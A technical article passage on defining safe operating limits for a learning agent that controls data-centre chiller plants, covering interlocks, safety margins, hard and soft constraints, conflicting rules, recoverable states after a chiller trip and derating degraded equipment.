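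Starting a chiller with cold condenser water is harder than keeping one running. Daikin Applied gives no fixed minimum condenser water temperature for starting, partly because refrigerant moves inside an idle machine. If free cooling sends cold water through an idle chiller's condenser, all the refrigerant may collect there, and the chiller will probably not start. On the first warm morning after a cold spell, an agent could then rely on a chiller that is unavailable.

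**Frequent starts.** ASHRAE says bearing wear usually depends more on the number of starts than on the hours run, and recommends a timer to prevent frequent restarts. Luo and colleagues' two-hour rule alone would still allow twelve starts a day, or more than 4,000 a year, so an engineer should limit the total as well as the spacing. Chillers with magnetic bearings may tolerate more starts because these bearings float the shaft without contact. Starts are becoming harder to limit in AI data centres, where Talib reports that swings in the computing load can make chillers switch on and off excessively.

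### Contracts, regulations and ranking

A tenant's contract may set a stricter temperature limit than the server class does. It can also specify where to measure the temperature and how long a high reading must last before it counts as a breach. If the contract limits the hourly average, the agent can allow a ten-minute peak that would breach a limit applied to every reading.

A European rule on server design requires manufacturers to declare each product's ASHRAE class, according to Electronics Cooling's *ASHRAE Technical Committee 9.9* (2019). The declaration gives the engineer a documented limit but does not oblige the data centre to stay within it.

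Chemical plants face stricter rules. Under 29 CFR 1910.119, OSHA, the US regulator of workplace safety, requires the owners of processes with large amounts of highly hazardous chemicals to keep written safety information, including safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition. Owners must also evaluate the consequences of deviating from these limits, including the effects on employees' health and safety. The rule would not normally cover a chiller plant with ordinary refrigerants, but its format is worth copying, because an engineer who later reads only "minimum flow 90 kg/s" can't tell whether breaking the limit wastes some energy or destroys a chiller.

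The oil industry also ranks its limits. The American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice RP 584, *Integrity Operating Windows* (2021), covers limits that keep damage to equipment predictable and acceptable. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) describes its three levels. Equipment deteriorates rapidly beyond a critical limit, typically within hours to days, while damage beyond a standard limit builds up over weeks to months. Informational limits apply to readings that engineers track for signs of long-term damage.

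Chillers can fail much faster than refinery pipes corrode, so the time scales need adjusting. A ranking for the example plant might look like this:

| Limit | Consequence of passing it | Time | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge curve | backward flow strains the bearings | seconds | critical |
| Minimum evaporator flow | water freezes and can split the tubes | minutes | critical |
| Supply water at 15 °C | servers get too warm; breach of contract | minutes to hours | critical |
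| Number of chiller starts | bearings wear out early | months | standard |
| Minimum water speed in the condenser | tubes foul and the chiller loses capacity | months | standard |
| Gap between refrigerant and water temperature | none directly; a growing gap suggests fouling | months to years | informational |

The supply temperature is there because of the servers, although RP 584 itself deals only with damage to the process equipment.

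A limit's level helps decide what the software should do. The software should never let the agent choose a command that it expects to break a critical limit. For a standard limit, it can keep a running total and tolerate a bad day. For an informational limit, it only needs to send the engineer a message. Luo and colleagues' building managers could not say how bad a small breach would be. Ranking may avoid this difficulty, because managers may find it easier to say whether a breach does harm within minutes or within months. When two limits conflict, the ranking also shows which to reconsider first.

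Ranked lists of limits still go out of date. Hall (2024), in *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment*, observes that sites often define such limits without a full programme to manage them, and that those with a programme don't sustain it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) notes that many refinery units now run at higher throughputs than their designers intended, often with different raw materials. Replacing a data hall's ordinary servers with denser ones changes its load in much the same way, and someone should then review the limits again.

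### Interlocks the agent cannot reach

Most critical limits on a chiller already have an interlock. The high-pressure protection, for example, is usually a dedicated switch that cuts the compressor's main run circuit. Trane describes a chiller that turns on the water flow when its evaporator gets too cold, even if the chiller is off. If an agent had stopped the pumps to save energy, this interlock would rightly restart them.

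IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries, requires any control system that does not meet the standard to be separate enough that its faults cannot compromise the safety systems. An agent that retrains every day could hardly meet the standard, since each retraining changes the assessed software. The agent should therefore have no way to change a trip setting, bypass an interlock or reset one after a trip.

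Shared sensors can undermine this separation. If the agent and the freeze protection use the same thermometer and it reads 4 K too high, the agent may overcool the water without triggering the freeze protection. ASHRAE notes that modern chillers often run many control functions on one microprocessor and combine several control points into a single sensor. An engineer should check which protections still have their own sensor and wiring before relying on them to catch the agent's mistakes.

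The envelope should also end well before the interlocks trip. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* describes the usual arrangement in process plants. A response zone, where operators or automatic controls try to bring the process back, separates the normal operating range from the safe limit. Some processes have a further buffer between the safe limit and the worst outcome, but many have none. For the example plant, the agent's lowest chiller setpoint could be 6 °C, the fallback could take over if the water fell to 4.5 °C, and the freeze protection could stop the chiller at 3 °C.

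An agent that treated the interlocks as its ordinary limits would repeatedly shut down chillers. Safety controls on centrifugal machines usually lock the compressor out until somebody resets it by hand, so a trip at night could take a chiller out of service until a technician arrives. Interlocks also fail occasionally. Suppose an interlock fails one time in every hundred that it is needed. If it is needed once a year, it will fail about once a century, but if an agent runs the plant so close to its limits that the interlock is needed every week, it will fail about once every two years.

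### The margin for the example plant

The example plant's supply water must not exceed 15 °C. The thermometer may read up to 0.5 K too low, and the water may rise up to 0.5 K above the setpoint before the chillers bring it back. If both happen at once, the water is 1 K warmer than the agent intended, so the highest setpoint it may choose is

15 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 14 °C

Both allowances are assumptions, and a real plant should replace them with measurements. Half a kelvin is plausible for a recently calibrated thermometer, but Luo and colleagues found two sensors on the same water that differed by about 1.1 K. The allowance for overshoot looks generous given that Daikin Applied says its chillers hold their setpoint to within 0.1 K, but the water temperature jumps when a chiller stops or the flow changes quickly. The plant's logs of those events are therefore a better guide than its logs of steady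 running.

Adding worst cases assumes that both errors reach their maximum together. If they are independent, this will be rare, and engineers often combine them statistically instead, by taking the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.7 K

This would raise the ceiling to about 14.3 °C. How much energy that saves follows roughly from the formula for an ideal refrigeration machine, in which

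work / heat removed = (T_hot − T_cold) / T_cold

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Take refrigerant that condenses at 36 °C and evaporates 1.1 K below the supply temperature. Lowering the supply from 15 to 14 °C then increases the work by about 5%. If the compressors draw 1,000 kW at peak load with 15 °C water, the two margins cost:

| Method | Margin | Ceiling | Extra power at peak |
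|---|---|---|---|
| Adding worst cases | 1.0 K | 14.0 °C | about 49 kW |
| Combining statistically | 0.7 K | 14.3 °C | about 34 kW |

The difference is 15 kW, or about 130 MWh a year if the plant ran at peak load all the time. The real saving would be smaller, since the load is usually lower and warmer water can make the pumps and fans use more power.

The statistical method also has a risk that the formula doesn't show. Suppose each 0.5 K is a 95% bound on its error, and the errors are normally distributed. If the agent always ran at its ceiling, the water would exceed 15 °C 2.5% of the time with a ceiling of 14.3 °C and about 0.3% of the time with a ceiling of 14 °C. But these figures are averages over many possible thermometers. The plant has only one, and if it reads 0.5 K low today, it will probably do so tomorrow. With that thermometer, the water would exceed 15 °C about a fifth of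 the time under the higher ceiling and 2.5% of the time under the lower one.

For this plant, adding the two errors is the better choice. The statistical method makes more sense when errors vary quickly or are numerous. Six independent errors of 0.5 K add up to 3 K but combine statistically to only 1.2 K, so a full 3 K margin would use extra energy to guard against a coincidence that may never happen. A better thermometer is another way to recover the energy lost to the margin. Reducing its error from 0.5 to 0.2 K would raise the ceiling to 14.3 °C, even with the worst-case errors added.

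Luo and colleagues used a margin that changed with each decision. Ten neural networks predicted each reading that had a limit. The agent averaged their predictions, moved the average towards the limit by one standard deviation, and rejected the command if the result broke the limit. With a ceiling of 14 °C, an average prediction of 13.6 °C would pass if the standard deviation were 0.3 K and fail if it were 0.5 K. The agent therefore kept further from the limit in unfamiliar conditions, where the predictions varied more. But all ten networks were trained on data from the same sensors, so they could all predict the same wrong temperature. This kind of margin accounts only for uncertainty in the forecast, so the plant still needs the fixed allowance for thermometer error.

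The list of limits should show each margin separately from the physical limit. The manufacturer has often added a margin already, and the control programmer may have added another. If the list gives only the resulting figure, the next engineer cannot tell that it includes these margins and may add yet another. For the example plant, the entry would read "limit 15 °C, sensor 0.5 K, overshoot 0.5 K, ceiling 14 °C". That ceiling is for normal running and does not allow for a chiller failure, so in many conditions the agent will have to keep the water colder.

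## Turning limits into rules a controller can apply

A controller can apply a limit only after somebody has written it as an inequality. Luo and colleagues kept a separate configuration for each building, with every limit written as an inequality between commands, sensor readings and constants. Most limits in a cooling plant take one of the six forms in this table, where u is a command, x is the measured condition of the plant and y is a predicted reading.

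| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | a ≤ u ≤ b | chiller setpoint from 6 to 14 °C |
| Change per step | −d ≤ u(now) − u(before) ≤ d | setpoint moves by at most 1.5 K in five minutes |
| Time between switches | t(next) − t(last) ≥ T | a chiller starts at most once in two hours |
| One operating mode | if mode = m, then u ∈ U(m) | tower water at least 13 °C while compressors run |
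| Linked variables | g(x, u) ≤ 0 | condenser water leaves at least 3.4 K warmer than the chilled water |
| Predicted maximum | max(y₁, …, y_H) ≤ b | supply water stays below 15 °C for the next half-hour |

### Ranges, steps and timers

Fixed ranges are the easiest to write, and Luo and colleagues use them for all twelve entries in their action table. They also gave each continuous command a step size and let the agent change it only by whole steps, because the equipment cannot follow very fine adjustments.

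A limit on the change per step protects the plant from sudden jumps. ASHRAE's *Addendum r to Guideline 36-2021* (2024) lowers the condenser-water setpoint by 1 °F (0.6 K) at a time and waits more than five minutes between changes. The limit can differ by direction. Warmer water leaves less time to deal with a failure, so the example plant might let its agent raise the setpoint by at most 0.5 K per step but lower it by up to 1.5 K. A step limit on the setpoint doesn't prevent every jump. Stopping one of two chillers at full load warms the water by 2.5 K in five minutes, even if the setpoint doesn't change.

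Control engineers call the minimum time between switches a dwell time. The method in *Switched Optimal Control with Dwell Time Constraints* (2025) starts from a plan of future switches, finds the first one that comes too early, holds a single mode for the full dwell time instead, and repeats the check. An agent that decides every five minutes can more simply remove the switch from its permitted commands until the dwell time has passed. The software has to record when each machine last switched, so x must include those times as well as the sensor readings.

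A timer also needs an exception for failures. In ASHRAE's (2021) chilled-water sequences, each combination of running machines has to last at least 15 minutes unless one of the machines becomes unavailable. A Trane manual reproduced by ManualsOnline describes three timers. The first delays starting another chiller until a rise in load has lasted, the second gives the plant time to respond before it adds yet another, and the third keeps a chiller running for a minimum time after it starts. The third should have priority over the other two, but the chiller's own safety controls override all three.

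### Modes and linked variables

Free cooling and compressor cooling have different limits, so some rules apply in only one mode. Luo and colleagues' agent always produced commands for both modes, and the plant carried out only those that applied.

Switching between modes needs its own rules. ASHRAE's sequences start a plant in free cooling only if the predicted water temperature is at least 0.6 K below the setpoint. They add a chiller when the supply has been 1.1 K too warm for 20 minutes, or 2.2 K too warm for ten. An office building can probably tolerate that delay. In the example plant at 3,000 kW, a complete failure of free cooling would warm the water by 2.2 K in about five minutes. After ten more minutes of waiting and five to start a chiller, water that began at 10 °C would reach about 18.6 °C. An engineer who copies a standard sequence into a data centre should recalculate its timers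 first.

Some limits link several variables. The minimum lift in the table is a simple case, because it compares two temperatures. Luo and colleagues give a much harder one:

t₁ ≤ min( h₃, 3 + max( h₁, min( l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂) ) ) )

t₁ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are a mix of sensor readings and values that the building managers chose and could change. Luo and colleagues don't identify them individually, but the formula looks like a common type of rule that allows warmer chilled water in cool weather. If so, o₁ is the outdoor temperature. The part with the fraction falls in a straight line from l₁ when the outdoor temperature is l₂ to h₁ when it is h₂. The inner min and the max keep the result between h₁ and l₁. The rule then adds a tolerance of 3 degrees and caps the total at h₃.

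As an example with invented numbers, suppose the line for chilled-water temperature falls from 12 °C when it is 10 °C outdoors to 8 °C when it is 30 °C outdoors. The tolerance is 1 K and the cap is 12.5 °C.

| Outdoor temperature | Straight line | Kept between 8 and 12 °C | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 13 °C | 12 °C | 12.5 °C |
| 20 °C | 10 °C | 10 °C | 11 °C |
| 35 °C | 7 °C | 8 °C | 9 °C |

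If somebody swaps the 8 and the 12, the max always returns 12 and the limit becomes 12.5 °C whatever the weather. The formula is still valid, so the software reports no error, and the agent may send its warmest water on the hottest day. Plotting the limit against outdoor temperature before installing the rule would reveal the mistake.

### Timescales and the two-hour rule

An engineer who sets a limit on a predicted maximum has to choose how far ahead to predict. Luo and colleagues trained their networks to predict the highest or lowest value of each limited reading over the next 15 minutes, which is too short for some decisions. In the earlier example of stopping one of two chillers at 4,000 kW, the water warms by only 1.1 K in the first 15 minutes, so a controller using that forecast would allow a command that breaks the limit after 70 minutes.

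The right horizon depends on how long an action's effects last. In Luo and colleagues' plants, a new water flow took effect within about five minutes, and most commands required looking 5 to 15 minutes ahead. Choosing how many chillers to run required looking much further ahead because of the two-hour rule on switching them. Before stopping a chiller, the agent had to predict whether the others could carry the load for the next two hours, or 24 of its five-minute steps. The order in which the chillers took turns could change only every few weeks, so the team left it out of the agent's control.

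A model trained for one horizon may work poorly for others, partly because each horizon needs different inputs. Luo and colleagues therefore used hand-written rules, based on expert knowledge and the plant's past data, to set the number of chillers running. The learned part of the agent then sets everything else, for which its 15-minute forecast is enough.

This made learning easier but removed an important decision from the learned part. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the number of chillers the most important part of the control problem because chillers use the most power.

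The alternative is to have the agent plan further ahead. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025) trained an agent to set the flow through each of four chillers at an Australian university, which also determines which ones run. The agent plans 24 hours ahead from a load forecast, carries out only the first step, then plans again. Over a two-month evaluation, it used 66 MWh, compared with 74 MWh for a version that considered one step at a time and 92 MWh for the existing rules.

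The study assumed that pipes lose no heat, so a real plant might save less. Its load forecasts also had a normalised error of about 24%. With an error of that size, the example plant could have a forecast of 3,000 kW but a real load of 3,700 kW, which one chiller cannot carry. A cautious written rule still seems better for a decision that the plant can't reverse for two hours. The rule could allow the agent to stop the second chiller only if the highest load forecast for the next two hours, plus the forecast's usual error, is below 3,500 kW.

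### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint rules a command out. A soft constraint leaves the command available at a price, which the controller adds to the energy it is trying to minimise:

energy + c × (kelvins above the limit)

The penalty c is in kWh per kelvin for each five-minute step. In the example plant at peak load, each kelvin of warmer water saves about 49 kW of compressor power, or 4 kWh per step. If c is 5, the penalty for a breach exceeds the energy saved, so the agent stays within the limit. If c is 3, the agent keeps warming the water until it reaches some other limit. At half load a kelvin saves only about 2 kWh per step, so a penalty of 3 is large enough. The agent would then break the limit only when the servers are busy, and a failure would warm the water fastest at peak load.

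A building manager who sets a penalty therefore has to decide how many kilowatt-hours a kelvin of excess temperature is worth. Managers rarely have reason to think in those terms, and the answer would depend on how long the breach lasts and what it affects. This probably explains why Luo and colleagues found it so hard to get penalty values from managers. With 24 observation constraints, the managers would also have had to weigh each penalty against all the others.

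Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar case against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements in machine learning. In one of their examples, it took seven training runs to find a penalty that made a neural network work without half its parameters. They also point out that lowering a penalty relaxes the requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas a change in a limit from 14 to 15 °C is obvious. They criticize penalties on the whole quantity rather than on the excess above a limit, but the penalty in the example plant is just as hard to choose and as easy to lower unnoticed.

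Not every limit can be hard, because nobody can guarantee a future sensor reading. Luo and colleagues accepted an agent that would satisfy the observation constraints whenever its forecasts were right, and adjusted it by hand when the forecasts were wrong.

Some limits that researchers call hard are large penalties. Musgrave and colleagues ranked their constraints and gave the agent a large negative reward for the most important one it was breaking. It could earn a positive reward for saving energy only after meeting all the hard constraints. The engineer therefore has to rank the constraints but doesn't have to decide how many kilowatt-hours a breach is worth. But *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that penalties in the reward do not guarantee that every decision will respect the limits. Musgrave and colleagues' agent went below the chillers' minimum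 load, one of the soft constraints, more often than the existing rules did, for short periods when the total load was under 300 kW. Three of the four chillers needed at least 340 kW each, so only the smallest could have carried such a load properly.

An engineer can also combine the two kinds. *DataCenterGym* (2026), a data-centre simulator, includes a predictive controller with hard limits on temperature and capacity, and soft limits that it may exceed by a variable amount called slack. In the example plant, a soft limit of this kind on tower-water temperature could read

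tower water ≤ 28 °C + s, with 0 ≤ s ≤ 1 K

The agent incurs a penalty for using s but can never let the temperature exceed 29 °C. The owner could also cap the total time above 28 °C at, say, two hours a month, which a manager can judge more easily than a penalty.

### When the rules leave no command

Rules that are sensible separately can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose the agent in the example plant chooses two temperatures on a cold night: s for the chilled water leaving the chillers and c for the water leaving their condensers. It has to follow three rules:

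- s ≥ 10 °C, because colder water wastes energy
- c ≥ s + 3.4 K, because the compressors need a minimum lift
- c ≤ 13 °C, because cool condenser water saves energy

Together, the first two rules require c to be at least 13.4 °C, which the third forbids. But any two of the rules are compatible, so an engineer who compared them in pairs would find nothing wrong. For example, only the third rule fails when s = 10 and c = 13.4, and only the first fails when s = 9 and c = 12.4. Such a conflict could easily arise if the third rule dated from a time when the plant supplied water at 9 °C.

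In Luo and colleagues' plants, managers had chosen some of the limit values themselves, which made conflicts more likely. When filtering left the agent with no commands, the team traced the failure through the successive rounds to the rules responsible, then asked Trane and the managers which of those rules were necessary. Luo and colleagues describe this process as time-consuming and error-prone.

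Part of this search can happen before the agent starts. A year of logs contains about 105,000 five-minute steps, and software can count the permitted commands in each. If a step has none, the software can remove one rule at a time and check whether any command becomes permitted. In the cold-night example, removing any one of the three rules makes a command permitted again, so all three contribute to the conflict. The software should also check hypothetical conditions, such as each chiller being out of service, because the logs may contain few failures.

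The list can be empty even when the rules don't conflict, because a search on a coarse grid can miss a narrow permitted region. Luo and colleagues estimated that even a grid with only four values for each continuous command would contain about 10 million combinations. Suppose the owner of the example plant relaxes the third rule to c ≤ 13.4 °C. This leaves one solution, s = 10 and c = 13.4, but an agent that changes c in steps of 0.5 K can choose only 13.0 or 13.5. The owner would have to relax the rule to 13.5 °C before the agent could find a solution.

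Software can also work out how far to relax the rules. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) keeps the hard rules fixed and finds the smallest total relaxation of the negotiable ones that makes some action possible. On the cold night, the lift rule is hard and the smallest total relaxation is 0.4 K. This could be applied to the first rule, to the third, or split between them; according to the method's description, the solution is generally not unique. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints* (2026) ranks the constraints and minimises violations of the higher-priority ones first, then the lower ones. If the owner cares more about the chilled-water rule, the condenser-water rule is relaxed by the full 0.4 K.

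Such a method is safer when it suggests repairs to the engineer than when it relaxes rules while the plant is running. Somebody has to decide beforehand which rules are negotiable, and a mistake there could relax a limit that protects a machine. Until somebody approves the repair, the agent should hand over control, as Luo and colleagues' agent did.

### Recoverable states

Even with a complete and consistent set of limits, an agent can obey every limit and still reach a state where a single equipment failure makes a violation unavoidable. At full load in the example plant, two chillers carry 7,000 kW and the third is on standby. If one trips, the shortfall is 3,500 kW and the water warms by about 0.5 K a minute, or 2.5 K in the five minutes before the standby is running. Water that was at 14 °C before the trip would reach 16.5 °C, and the agent could do nothing after the trip to keep it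 within the 15 °C limit.

A recoverable state is one from which some permitted sequence of actions keeps the plant within its limits, even after a stated failure. Here the stated failure is the loss of one chiller. The highest setpoint that leaves the plant recoverable at full load is the 15 °C limit minus the two margins from the previous section and the 2.5 K of warming:

15 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 11.5 °C

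In control theory, a set of states is controlled invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted sequence of commands keeps the system in the set forever. *Filtering for Liveness* (2026) warns that the set of all states within the limits is unlikely to have this property when commands are bounded, for example by a chiller's capacity. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) gives the example of an object moving towards a boundary so fast that it crosses even under maximum braking. If the permitted set contains states like this, the set has to shrink, and rewriting the formula that describes it doesn't help.

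*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) traces controlled invariance to work by Bertsekas in 1972. In the paper, the losing set is the set of states from which a controller can't stay safe indefinitely. If a check of the next step covers only part of the losing set, a command can pass it and still lead to a breach later.

Exact sets of this kind are extremely hard to compute for nonlinear systems, according to *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025). A common shortcut is to choose one backup plan in advance and find the states from which it works. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines the recoverable set for such a plan as the states from which the plan keeps the system within its limits for a fixed time and ends somewhere the system can stay safely. This set may exclude states that a better response could save, but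 an engineer can calculate it. In the example plant, the backup plan is to run the remaining chillers at full output and start the standby.

The five-minute warming is 1 K for every 1,400 kW of shortfall, so the highest recoverable setpoint is

14 °C − shortfall after one trip / 1,400

with the shortfall in kilowatts.

| Load | Chillers running | Shortfall after one trip | Highest setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
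| 7,000 kW | 2 | 3,500 kW | 11.5 °C |
| 5,000 kW | 2 | 1,500 kW | 12.9 °C |
| 3,000 kW | 2 | none | 14.0 °C |
| 3,000 kW | 1 | 3,000 kW | 11.9 °C |
| 7,000 kW | 3 | none | 14.0 °C |

One chiller carrying 3,000 kW needs almost as cold a setpoint as two carrying 7,000 kW, so a light load doesn't necessarily allow warmer water. At full load, the owner can either supply colder water or run the spare chiller. Supplying water at 11.5 °C instead of 14 °C takes about 120 kW more compressor power. Running all three chillers avoids this but uses more pumping power, and each chiller then runs at two-thirds of its capacity, which may be more or less efficient.

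The warmer setpoints in the table are safe only while the load stays the same. If two chillers are carrying 3,000 kW with water at 14 °C and the load climbs towards 7,000 kW, the water has to be 2.5 K colder by the time the load gets there. To cool it that much, the chillers must remove about 1,050 MJ of extra heat. At 6,000 kW they have 1,000 kW of spare capacity and need over 17 minutes, but at 7,000 kW they have none and cannot cool the water at all. A controller using a rule based on this table would therefore need a forecast of the load, or permission to start the third chiller early.

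A fixed limit of 11.5 °C avoids the problem. No single trip leaves a shortfall above 3,500 kW, as long as the running chillers can carry the load before the trip and a standby is available. The agent's permitted range narrows from 6–14 °C to 6–11.5 °C. The fixed limit wastes some energy at low load, but an engineer can check it easily, and the example plant uses it.

The 11.5 °C figure still depends on how the real plant behaves. The calculation treats the water as well mixed, but if water flowed past an idle chiller without mixing, the supply temperature would jump by 2.8 K almost at once, and the setpoint would have to be about 11.2 °C. The start time matters more, because each extra minute lowers the limit by another 0.5 K. One of ASHRAE's sequences for adding a chiller first reduces the output of the machines already running, allowing up to five minutes for this. It then waits a minute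 for the flow to settle and 40 seconds after starting a pump, and opens a valve slowly before it starts the chiller. ASHRAE says that modern chillers often don't need the reduction in output. After a trip, the reduction would do harm, because it takes cooling away when the plant is already short of it.

After a successful recovery at full load, the two running chillers can only just carry the load, so the water stays 2.5 K warmer until the load falls or the failed chiller returns. A second trip would push the water temperature past the limit. The definition covers only the failure that the engineer stated, so the list of rules should name that failure next to the 11.5 °C figure.

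The backup plan can also stop working. In August 2023, lightning caused a dip in grid voltage that shut down chillers at a Microsoft site in Sydney. Thirteen of them didn't restart automatically, and staff had to restart them one by one on the roof. By the time they reached the last five, the chilled water was too warm and the chillers' own protection blocked the restart, according to Microsoft's account in DatacenterDynamics. The two affected halls needed four chillers and had seven. Microsoft had to shut down servers so the water could cool enough for the chillers to restart.

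An envelope designed for one chiller trip wouldn't have covered this failure, but the engineer can still work out how much time the staff would have. If the example plant's chillers could not start with water above 20 °C, a complete loss of cooling at full load would leave about eight and a half minutes if the water was initially at 11.5 °C, and six minutes if it was at 14 °C.

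## Changing the envelope when equipment is degraded

The 11.5 °C limit keeps the example plant recoverable after a chiller trip only if the standby chiller can deliver its full 3,500 kW. After a few years of service it may deliver less, and the supply temperature will look normal until the plant needs the standby at full output. The envelope therefore has to change with the condition of the equipment. Engineers mostly do this by derating, which means lowering the capacity they assume a machine has because its condition has worsened.

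### How machines lose capacity

Heat exchangers foul over months or years, but a fan can fail suddenly. When a cooling-tower fan stops, the condenser water comes back warmer and every chiller on that loop has to produce more lift, so one failed fan can slightly reduce the capacity of all three chillers.

Valve faults are less obvious. A chiller can't provide cooling if its water valve is stuck shut, but its panel may still show it as ready. If an idle chiller's valve sticks open, warm return water flows through the chiller uncooled and mixes into the supply. A stuck changeover valve can prevent free cooling without reducing any chiller's capacity, so capacity figures alone are not enough to describe the state of a plant.

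A machine under repair provides no capacity until the technician returns it to service. Technicians lock off its power so that nobody can start it while they work, but a control system that receives only a "stopped, no fault" status may still count it as a standby. The owner should require someone to record the lockout in the control system before the work begins.

### Estimating what is left

The heat a chiller removes is easy to calculate:

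cooling = flow × 4.19 × (temperature in − temperature out)

With 150 kg/s of water flowing through each of two chillers, each kelvin of difference between the inlet and outlet water temperatures represents about 630 kW of cooling. At full output, the difference is 5.6 K. If a chiller's two thermometers are each wrong by 0.5 K in opposite directions, the calculated cooling output is off by about 630 kW, nearly as much as the 700 kW a chiller loses when it drops to 80% of its capacity. Engineers can remove most of this error by circulating water with the compressor off, when both thermometers should read the same, and subtracting any difference from later measurements.

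The formula gives the chiller's current cooling output, which may be much less than its capacity. At 60% load, a chiller that has lost a fifth of its capacity still holds its setpoint. The loss appears only when the compressor runs at its maximum and the water still leaves too warm. A standby chiller seldom runs that hard, so the plant's logs contain the least evidence about the chiller whose capacity matters most after a trip.

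Fouling can be estimated at part load from the approach, the temperature gap between the condensing refrigerant and the water leaving the condenser. The heat that the condenser passes per kelvin, which engineers write as UA, is

UA = flow × 4.19 × ln( (approach + rise in water temperature) / approach )

Suppose the water warms by 5 K, and the approach has grown from 1.1 to 2.2 K at the same load and flow. The logarithm falls from 1.71 to 1.19, so the condenser has lost about 31% of its UA. The refrigerant has to condense 1.1 K hotter, which takes about 5% more compressor work by the ideal formula used earlier for margins. If the motor is already at its limit, cooling falls by only about 5%. Condenser fouling alone would have to raise the approach above 6 K to cut cooling by 20%, so a chiller at 80% of its capacity probably has another fault as well, such as a refrigerant leak.

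Software can also learn to recognise faults from test data. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026) lists several studies that used ASHRAE's tests of faults at graded levels of severity on a 90-ton (about 320 kW) chiller. One study compared classifiers that worked directly on the readings with classifiers that first predicted what the readings should be and then classified the differences. Graded data are useful for derating because the engineer needs to know how severe a fault is as well as which fault it is. But the test chiller has less than a tenth of the capacity of one in the example plant, so a method that works on it may need new data from a larger machine.

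A single percentage can also be wrong for part of the year. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which organises knowledge about faults in building cooling and ventilation, warns that the same fault has very different effects in different operating conditions. A chiller that reaches 80% in April, when its condenser water is cool, may reach less in August. An engineer who tests it in spring should use the manufacturer's performance data to correct the result for the hottest expected day, and leave some margin for error in the correction.

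### The jump after cleaning

Cleaning restores a chiller's efficiency at once, so data collected before the cleaning no longer reflect how the chiller performs. Luo and colleagues retrained their agent daily on all the data collected so far, which grew by about 300 records a day. After a year on a dirty chiller, three days of clean operation would make up less than 1% of such a data set. The model would keep predicting the dirty chiller's behaviour unless the engineer gave recent data more weight or supplied the approach temperature as an input.

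This delay mostly wastes energy after cleaning, because the agent runs more equipment than it needs, but it is dangerous after a sudden loss of capacity. If software estimates capacity as a 30-day average and a chiller drops from 100% to 80% overnight, the estimate is still about 93% ten days later, which overstates the chiller's capacity by about 470 kW.

The credited capacity should fall as soon as there is good evidence of a loss, and rise again only after a test at high load. Cleaning the condenser is not enough on its own to justify raising it, because the fault may have been in the compressor.

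### The example plant with a weak standby

Suppose the standby chiller has dropped to 80% of its capacity, or 2,800 kW, and the load is 7,000 kW. Two healthy chillers are running with the supply at 11.5 °C. One trips, and the supply warms by 2.5 K to 14 °C in the five minutes before the standby starts. With a healthy standby, the warming would stop there. With the degraded one, the two running chillers provide only 6,300 kW, and the 700 kW shortfall keeps warming the water by 0.1 K a minute. The supply passes the 14 °C ceiling as soon as the standby is running, and if the thermometer and overshoot errors are at their worst, it passes the real 15 °C limit at the same moment.

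If all three chillers are already running when a healthy one trips, the shortfall is 700 kW from the start. The water then takes 25 minutes to warm from 11.5 to 14 °C, which gives the staff time to shed load by moving or stopping some of the computing.

| Heat load | Lasting shortfall | Time to reach 14 °C, two running | Time to reach 14 °C, three running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,300 kW | none | never | never |
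| 6,500 kW | 200 kW | 17 minutes | 87 minutes |
| 6,750 kW | 450 kW | 8 minutes | 39 minutes |
| 7,000 kW | 700 kW | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |

Above 6,300 kW the agent must therefore keep all three chillers running. The plant also loses N+1 redundancy at these loads, because if either healthy chiller fails, the other two can't carry the load. Running the third chiller early only gives time to respond, so the envelope should permit loads above 6,300 kW only if somebody can shed up to 700 kW within that time.

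Lowering the supply water to 10 °C extends the time available at full load from 25 minutes to 40 and takes roughly 70 kW of extra compressor power. With three chillers running, there are 2,800 kW of spare capacity, so the agent could cool the loop to that temperature in about four minutes.

The 6,300 kW threshold depends on the capacity estimate. If the true capacity could be as low as 75%, the threshold should be 6,125 kW. The agent also has to start the third chiller before the load reaches the threshold, and the two-hour rule means it shouldn't stop that chiller again because of a brief dip in load.

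### One envelope, a table or a formula

An engineer can allow for degradation by writing a single envelope for the worst case. In the example plant, this works well if the worst case is one chiller at 80%. The agent would run three chillers whenever the load exceeded 6,300 kW, whatever their condition, and the owner would pay for some unnecessary pumping on the busiest days. A single envelope works badly if it must also allow for one chiller being out for repair. If one of the remaining two then failed, the other could carry only 3,500 kW, so the agent would have no permission to act above half the peak load, even when all three chillers were healthy.

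A table gives each combination of equipment conditions its own envelope. The agent then loses freedom only when something is actually wrong, but the table can become enormous. Luo and colleagues' agent could run up to three each of chillers, cooling towers, condenser-water pumps and chilled-water pumps. If each of these twelve machines can be healthy, reduced or out of service, the number of combinations is

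3¹² = 531,441

An engineer who needed ten minutes to check each one would take about 44 years of full-time work.

The table is much smaller if it records only how many machines are in each condition, not which ones. Three identical machines can divide among three conditions in only ten ways, so four groups of three give 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations, or about ten months of checking. This works only if the machines in each group are interchangeable. Guo and Barooah gave every chiller and tower in their simulated plant its own model because earlier work could represent only identical ones. If one of the three chillers is a different size, its group has 18 combinations instead of ten, and the whole table has 18,000. Identical chillers also stop being interchangeable if two of them share an electrical supply that can fail.

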